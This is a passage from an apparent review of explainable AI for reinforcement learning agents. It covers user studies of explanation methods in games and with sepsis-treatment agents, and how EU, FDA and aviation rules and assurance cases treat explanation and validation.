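The explanations did not reliably improve predictions. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and when the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, every group did worse than guessing. At three other decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. People with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

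### Combining summaries with other explanations

A saliency map covers one moment, while a HIGHLIGHTS summary shows several important moments from a game, so each might supply what the other lacks. An online experiment with 133 people tested the combination on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. It used a version of HIGHLIGHTS that ranks states by the gap between the two best Q-values, because the lowest Q-value often belonged to an action that the agent had hardly tried. Each participant watched one kind of clip and picked the better player from each pair of agents. These are the shares of correct choices, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

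| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 70% | 71% |

Without saliency maps, people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones. The maps may have helped people who watched random clips, though that difference was not quite significant, and they made almost no difference for people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips. When participants had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent, the choice of clips again made a clear difference, but the maps did not. People who had the maps mentioned them in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers.

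Reward decomposition did better in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). It helped people identify agents' preferences in both Pac-Man and a driving task, while HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped only in Pac-Man. Combining the two was no better overall than reward decomposition alone. The test suited reward decomposition, because participants had to identify which rewards the agents valued, and its bars show that almost directly.

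### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used one of the tests that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw game situations with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four. They tried four kinds of explanation and rated how well each had helped them understand the goal:

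| Explanation | Correct answers | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

A sentence stating the next action hardly counts as an explanation, and people who saw it did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They still rated it almost as highly as the video. When they felt very confident about an answer based on that sentence, they were right only 20.8 per cent of the time. The expected rewards were more useful than the sentence but got the lowest rating. Much of their advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative expected rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign.

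The video's success is also ambiguous because people may have worked out the agent's goal by watching it play, as they could for any player, without learning anything about what produced its behaviour.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Yet SARFA maps had helped chess players solve puzzles in Puri and colleagues' experiment, and blur maps had helped students surveyed by Greydanus and colleagues spot a network that relied on planted hints. The useful information in those studies was a location, such as an important piece or a row of pixels. To infer an agent's goal from a location, people have to guess why the agent depends on it, and they tend to guess the reason a human player would have.

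### Doctors prescribing with the AI Clinician

Doctors bring years of training to a treatment decision, so they might make better use of an explanation than players of Ms. Pac-Man, who know the rules of the game but little about the agent. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, with 86 intensive care doctors and the AI Clinician, the table of recommended sepsis treatments. Three of the researchers, Komorowski, Gordon and Faisal, had helped to build the AI Clinician.

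Each doctor read 16 patient records on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. The information on the screen varied from patient to patient:

- the record alone (the baseline);
- the record and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the record and the AI Clinician's recommended doses;
- the record, the recommended doses and an explanation.

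Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how far each addition moved the doses from the baseline:

| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI advice with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

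The advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not measurably alter the size of the change. Doctors also did not take longer when they had an explanation to read. They rated the explanations as not very useful, at 2.22 out of 5 for doctors in training and 1.97 for senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice.

The result may reflect this particular explanation more than explanations in general. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for her row of the table. This shows why the program put her in that row, but not why it recommends that dose for the row, which is what a doctor would want to know. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone may already have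 persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

A larger shift would not necessarily have been an improvement, because the measure counts a change in either direction and the experiment had no correct doses to compare with. The experiment shows that advice influences doctors, but not whether they resist bad advice.

### What doctors look at when the advice is dangerous

The same team's next experiment included bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin as the patient, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter acting as the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, and prescribed once before seeing any advice and again afterwards. The advice was invented. For four patients it was safe, and for two it was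 an extreme overdose or underdose. A large screen showed the advice together with four explanations:

- a sentence comparing the Q-value of the recommended doses with those of the alternatives;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five most important features;
- the three training examples with the most influence on the advice.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). The physicians usually rejected the unsafe vasopressor doses. Their final prescriptions differed from the advice by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when it was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe.

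Physicians did not clearly look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues say the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation. Their averages suggest a somewhat larger role for the explanations, since the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

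The explanations also could not reveal the danger, because the researchers used the same ones for safe and unsafe advice about a given patient. A real agent's predicted risk of death would depend on the dose it recommended. The experiment therefore shows that physicians can recognise an extreme dose without help from an explanation. It does not show whether an explanation that matched the advice would help them recognise a less obvious error.

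Physicians gave the explanations an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at each explanation. This is another reason to be wary of self-reports, although eye fixations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a physician may understand a chart at a glance and spend far longer on a confusing paragraph.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

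Two recent studies compared different kinds of explanation by testing them with clinicians. Both used models that predict what will happen to a patient or where the patient should go, rather than agents that recommend a series of treatments.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and physicians about a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will soon die or need intensive care. The explanations were scores for each measurement, a version of the patient changed to lower the predicted risk, and a rule. The scores did best. On a scale from −2 to 2, clinicians' average agreement that an explanation had increased their trust was 0.54 for scores, 0.37 for changed patients and 0.30 for rules. Nearly half wanted to see several kinds together, and most preferred short versions.

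The model classified all five patients in that study as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high risk. The model was therefore never obviously wrong, so the study could not show whether the added trust would have lasted if the model had made a mistake.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians reviewed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, and half the predictions were wrong. The clinicians found SHAP scores the easiest to understand and generally preferred them to a small decision tree and to a Bayesian network (a readable model built from probabilities). Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP for 72 per cent of cases, but emergency doctors chose it for only 44 per cent. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors use in their heads.

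These preferences may not carry over to an agent that recommends treatment. A list of scores can remind a doctor why a patient is in danger, but to judge a dose she also needs to know how the patient would do on a different one, which the scores do not show.

### When an explanation makes bad advice more convincing

The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct one, they must have accepted at least 72 per cent of the wrong ones. This looks like over-reliance, or accepting advice without enough checking, but the explanations may not have caused it. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and the wrong predictions always came last and seem to have involved borderline patients. The study also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and those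 decisions may not always have been the best ones.

Experiments that vary the explanation provide stronger evidence. Nagendran and colleagues describe one from outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but a good explanation had no more influence than a poor one. People may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. In another experiment, on choosing antidepressants, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately bad recommendations.

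An explanation can protect a patient from bad advice only if the doctor reads it, notices something wrong with it and then rejects the advice. The doctor can't notice an error if the explanation contains none, as with the advice against a second drug for the invented sepsis patient.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians made decisions about real sepsis cases with AI recommendations. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another. A yes-or-no measure of agreement would not capture this partial acceptance.

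### Designs that might help

One proposal is to show doctors how uncertain the advice is. The AI Clinician's recommendations in the 2023 experiment had no margins of error, and Nagendran and colleagues suggest that including them might have led doctors to follow the advice more closely. That would be an improvement only if doctors followed the good advice more and the bad advice less. When an agent has few similar patients to learn from, a wide margin could help by giving the doctor a reason to rely on her own judgement.

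But a margin of error covers only the kinds of error its designers modelled. With 1,000 records for each option, the invented agent's two estimates of the risk of death would each have a margin of about three percentage points or less. The gap between the estimates is far larger, so the margins would make the wrong advice look reliable.

Another proposal is to give doctors the evidence for and against an action and let them weigh it. For the invented patient, the evidence for withholding the drug would be the lower death rate among those who did not get it. The evidence against would be that doctors tend to give the drug to sicker patients, and that the agent has no record of mottled skin. The evidence against would be more useful to her doctor than any explanation of the agent's calculation, but someone has to know what to include, and an agent trained only on the records cannot supply it.

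Giving doctors more of the reasoning to do can also backfire. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* describes the largest experiment so far, with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The researchers first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. The system improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but did significantly worse in complex cases. The physicians then made six complex decisions with one of three types of advice, which left them different amounts of the reasoning:

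| | Optimal decisions |
|---|---|
| Always following the AI's recommendations | 31.8% |
| Physicians with a less prescriptive type of advice | 42.9% |
| Physicians with simple recommendations | 56.3% |

Physicians given simple recommendations did far better than the recommendations themselves, so they were not accepting the advice blindly. They also did significantly better than physicians given less prescriptive advice, perhaps because a definite proposal is easier to criticise than a looser one. These figures do not show whether either group did better than it would have without advice.

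The results are more encouraging about doctors than those of the COVID-19 study, but the tasks were different. Doctors who manage sepsis every day may have firm views about a dose, which would make them harder to mislead than someone predicting a hospital admission. In either setting, a sensible precaution is to have doctors record their own decision before they see the advice, as in the eye-tracking experiment, so that researchers can tell whether the advice made the decision better or worse.

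### Measuring better decisions without a right answer

Counting good decisions is hard in sepsis treatment because there is no agreed right dose for most patients. The eye-tracking team avoided this problem by making the unsafe doses extreme. When colleagues rated the cases beforehand, 93 per cent of the ratings agreed on which advice was safe. But doctors are most likely to catch extreme errors unaided, so such errors are a poor test of whether explanations help.

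A better experiment of this kind would use moderately bad doses and explanations that match them. Nagendran and colleagues outline a design with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If explanations help, doctors given good ones should reject more unsafe advice without rejecting more safe advice.

Where experts disagree about the dose, the only convincing measure is what happens to patients. A trial could give some doctors the agent's advice alone and others the advice with an explanation, then compare deaths. Suppose about 22 per cent of patients die and the explanation would save two more in every hundred. By a common rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group is

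n ≈ 16 × 0.22 × 0.78 / 0.02² ≈ 6,900

The experiments with the AI Clinician and in the simulation suite had 86 and 19 doctors, and none of their prescriptions reached a patient.

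## What regulators and safety engineers accept as justification

A company that wants hospitals to use a sepsis agent has to persuade regulators as well as doctors. Regulators in Europe and the United States want to know whether people can understand and check the agent's advice, and whether evidence shows that following it is safe. An explanation can help people understand and check the advice, but it doesn't by itself show that the advice is safe to follow.

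### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because a product law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, covers them and requires an outside body to assess them before sale. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance, this second group includes all medical devices above the lowest class, so it would almost certainly include a commercial dosing agent. It does not include an agent that a hospital builds for its own patients under the exemption for in-house devices, even though a wrong dose would do the same harm.

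Article 13 of the EU AI Act (European Commission's consolidated text) requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it reached in tests, and any foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act leaves open how far an agent must explain a particular dose. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) likewise conclude in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that the Act ensures users receive documentation but does not mandate explanation tools.

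*Article 14* of the European Commission's text requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The invented sepsis patient's doctor could therefore reject the advice against a second drug. But the doctor would learn that the agent has no record of mottled skin only if the maker had thought to include this in the instructions.

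The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The current starting dates are:

| Provision | Systems listed in Annex III | Medical devices that need outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, information for users | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
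| Article 86, explanation of a decision | 2 August 2026 | Does not apply |

A device already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can limit the corresponding duties under the Act. Members of the European Parliament had considered going further by taking medical devices out of the full high-risk rules. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed this as a danger to patients. The final regulation took only machinery out of those rules.

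In the European Commission's text, Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. If an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask about the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient could invoke it against a triage system but not against a dosing agent that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Commentators sometimes miss this limit. For example, *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes the duty to explain as applying to high-risk systems in general.

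artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2026 as the date when the right took effect. It may still be hard to use before December 2027, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until then. Nor is there a settled standard for a sufficient explanation. When the Spanish AI regulator revised AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) last December, the European standard on transparency and oversight was still a draft.

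### What a person can learn about an automated decision

The GDPR, the European data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk.

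The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in terms the customer could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough, but the court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

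The court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, and the word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. A plausible story that a language model made up about the credit score would not be enough. But the ruling covers only what the customer may learn. For the sepsis agent, a truthful explanation might be that it would have recommended the second drug if the patient's norepinephrine dose had reached 0.40. Her family could understand this explanation, but the agent's recommendation would still be wrong.

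It is also doubtful that the GDPR right covers this patient, because a doctor makes the final decision. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, which is supposed to protect patients, can weaken their legal claim to an explanation. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that the same applies when a doctor nearly always accepts an agent's dose, though that would extend the ruling well beyond credit.

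### The FDA's independent-review test

American law gives explanation a different role. Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, on condition that doctors can check the basis of its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its interpretation in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is available as a transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but the law is. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

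1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as continuous readings from a monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

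One of the FDA's examples is software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and recommends several options for intravenous fluids, a task close to sepsis treatment. This software can be exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion.

A sepsis agent would probably fail at several points. If it reads a continuous blood pressure signal, it fails the first criterion. If it outputs one dose of vasopressor when other doses would also be reasonable, it gives a specific treatment directive and fails the third. (The FDA is more lenient when only one option is clinically appropriate, but that is seldom true of vasopressor doses.)

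The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet because the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot satisfy it. A doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and urgency makes automation bias worse. A better explanation would not change this. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so one could argue that the term does not cover an agent that advises every four hours. However, the FDA's examples of regulated software include a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, and a decision about septic shock is at least as urgent.

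Suppose the company redesigns the agent to use individual test results, offer a ranked list of options and advise only on decisions that can wait. The FDA then recommends giving doctors a plain description of the method, the data behind it, the results of clinical studies, and anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. It also wants doctors to understand how the logic applied to this patient. Shapley values or a decision tree could help explain that, but most of the recommendations concern the quality of the evidence.

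The FDA also expects the inputs not to "omit material information", and the invented agent does not meet this expectation because it does not record mottled skin. Even if that omission were harmless, it is hard to see how a doctor could independently review the agent's advice. She can read a published guideline that software applies, but this agent bases its advice on an estimate from thousands of old records, and she cannot check at the bedside whether those patients were comparable to hers.

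Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it counts as a medical device, and its maker will generally need evidence of safety and effectiveness first. If the software passes, the FDA does not review it as a device. A persuasive but misleading explanation could therefore do more damage here than under the European rules, because the doctor's ability to check the advice replaces the regulator's review.

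### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates two audiences for explanations that medical rules tend to treat together. During development and after an incident, engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the system produces its outputs, and they have time to study logs and run tests. During operation, pilots and air traffic controllers need information relevant to the decision they are making, in a form and at a time that lets them use it.

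For a sepsis agent, this would mean that mainly developers and investigators use probes, Shapley values and large trees. The doctor might see a warning that the training data included few similar patients, or that a blood pressure reading is missing. That would address some of the complaints doctors made in experiments about explanations. Developers would also have to keep records that let investigators reconstruct a recommendation after a patient comes to harm.

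When a collision-avoidance system instructs a pilot to climb, there is no time for an explanation. The pilot is trained to begin within about five seconds, even if a controller has just given the opposite instruction. Pilots can follow the system because engineers and regulators examined it thoroughly beforehand. The FDA treats time-critical software on the same principle, that someone else must have checked the system if the user cannot check its advice.

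EASA's 2024 guidance paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. The AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

### How an assurance case works

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the railways often organise their evidence in an assurance case, called a safety case when the subject is safety. It consists of a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two. The FDA already recommends one for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs such as vasopressors into a patient's vein.

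A case for the agent might start from this claim: in the named intensive care units, adults with septic shock are at least as safe when doctors receive the agent's advice on starting vasopressin as they are under current practice. The wording matters because it limits the claim to certain patients, hospitals and decisions, and because it covers the doctors and the agent together. Engineers then divide the claim into smaller ones until evidence can bear on each. The evidence might include:

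| Evidence | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps or Shapley values | In the cases tested, the advice does not depend much on an irrelevant input, such as the bed number | The dose is right, or the agent has no other faults |
| A verified tree | The tree never recommends a dose outside set limits | The limits are right, or a network that the tree imitates also obeys them |
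| Off-policy estimates | The policy is promising enough to study further | Fewer patients would die, if doctors acted on signs that nobody recorded |
| Simulated cases with doctors | Doctors usually reject certain dangerous doses | They would notice a subtle error on a busy ward |
| A randomised trial | On average, patients do at least as well with the advice | Every recommendation is right, or a later version of the agent is safe |

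Developers have to explain in the argument why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The invented agent estimates a lower risk of death without the second drug. To conclude from this that withholding the drug is safer, the developers must assume that treated and untreated patients in the same recorded state were equally ill. Once that assumption is written down, a reviewer can ask an intensive care doctor whether it is true. The doctor may mention mottled skin, which the recorded state leaves out, and the estimate would then no longer support the claim. A saliency map of the same recommendation would not show the reviewer this assumption.

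Other evidence is still useful alongside a trial, because a trial can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). Verification can prove that a decision tree never chooses a specified dose, whatever the input. An ethics committee would also want evidence of this kind before letting doctors test the agent on anyone. Much of the evidence researchers can produce about an agent today is therefore better suited to justifying a careful trial than routine use.

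Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) carried out part of this process for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. With expert advice, they defined four hazardous scenarios in sepsis treatment and used past records to check how often the agent's recommendations matched them. The agent made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of the scenarios, and the difference in the fourth was not significant. They then changed the reward to penalise such choices, and the retrained agent was safer by the same measure. This is useful evidence about known hazards, but it cannot show how patients would have fared. The researchers also acknowledge that doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for some of their apparently hazardous decisions.

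Assurance cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A team that has spent years on an agent may look for evidence that it works and neglect evidence that it does not. Independent reviewers help if they can challenge the claim and see the data.

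### Is validation enough?

Some researchers see little need to explain an agent's individual recommendations if a trial shows that patients do better with it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made an influential argument of this kind in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They hold that current methods cannot assure a doctor that a particular decision is correct. A heat map may highlight the right part of an X-ray without showing how the model used it, and the doctor tends to assume that the model looked for whatever she would have looked for herself. They would rely instead on thorough validation, in the hospital where the model was built and elsewhere, but they still consider explanations useful for developing and auditing models.

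Alex John London reached a similar conclusion from the history of medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that careful testing is a better basis for trust than theories about mechanisms, which are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed the danger of relying on theory. Certain drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors had good physiological reasons to expect them to save lives, but more patients in the trial died on the drugs than on a placebo.

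But the comparison with drugs has two weaknesses. A doctor may not know how aspirin works in the body, but she prescribes it on the basis of a diagnosis and a rule that other doctors can inspect. Nobody can inspect the rule an opaque agent uses to choose a treatment. An agent also makes many different prescribing decisions, and the main result of a trial is their average effect. Suppose the agent's advice lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points for 95 per cent of patients and raises it by 10 points for the rest. The trial would show an average benefit of 1.4 points (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10), and the harm to one patient in twenty might go unnoticed.

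Supporters of validation can reply that drugs also harm some patients, and that explanations would not necessarily identify which ones. Analysing the trial by type of patient would be a more direct way to look for them. This is a good reply when the trial is large and someone has thought of the right groups. An explanation can help by suggesting which groups to examine.

The best argument for explanations is that they help detect errors. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The prediction may have been accurate in that hospital, but it could fail wherever visiting habits differed. Other models they describe recognised COVID-19 from X-rays partly by letters printed on the image. In both cases, researchers found the fault by examining the model, without relying on a doctor at the bedside to notice it. This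 fits the view of Ghassemi and colleagues, who accept explanations as a tool for auditors.

Validation can itself be faulty. Abgrall and colleagues cite the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial tool that warns of low blood pressure during surgery, as effective despite having no simple physiological explanation. But Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued in 2022 that studies had overestimated its performance because of how they selected data. To find a flaw like that, researchers have to examine how a model's inputs relate to the outcome, so explaining a model overlaps with validating it.

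Responsibility is harder to settle by testing. Abgrall and colleagues ask how doctors can answer for decisions based on models they do not fully understand. One reply is that doctors already answer for their use of laboratory tests and MRI scanners without understanding every part of the technology, and that human judgement is often hard to explain too. But a doctor needs to know when a test or an agent is unreliable. She can reasonably take responsibility for following an agent's advice if she knows which patients it suits, how it performed in trials and when to ignore it. An unfaithful explanation would make her position worse, because others may blame her for missing an error that the explanation concealed.

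Consent also requires reasons, though perhaps not the agent's own. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it performs poorly and what the alternatives are. Most of this information comes from validation, and a patient choosing between treatments can use it more easily than a list of Shapley values. People in septic shock are often too ill to discuss treatment, so the doctor may give these reasons to a relative, who is likely to ask why this treatment is better than another.

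The two sides disagree less about sepsis agents than they do in general. London's argument supports using an opaque treatment that has passed a rigorous test, but no sepsis agent described here has passed one. Until one does, a doctor who follows an agent's advice has no trial to rely on and no explanation that can make up for the lack of one.
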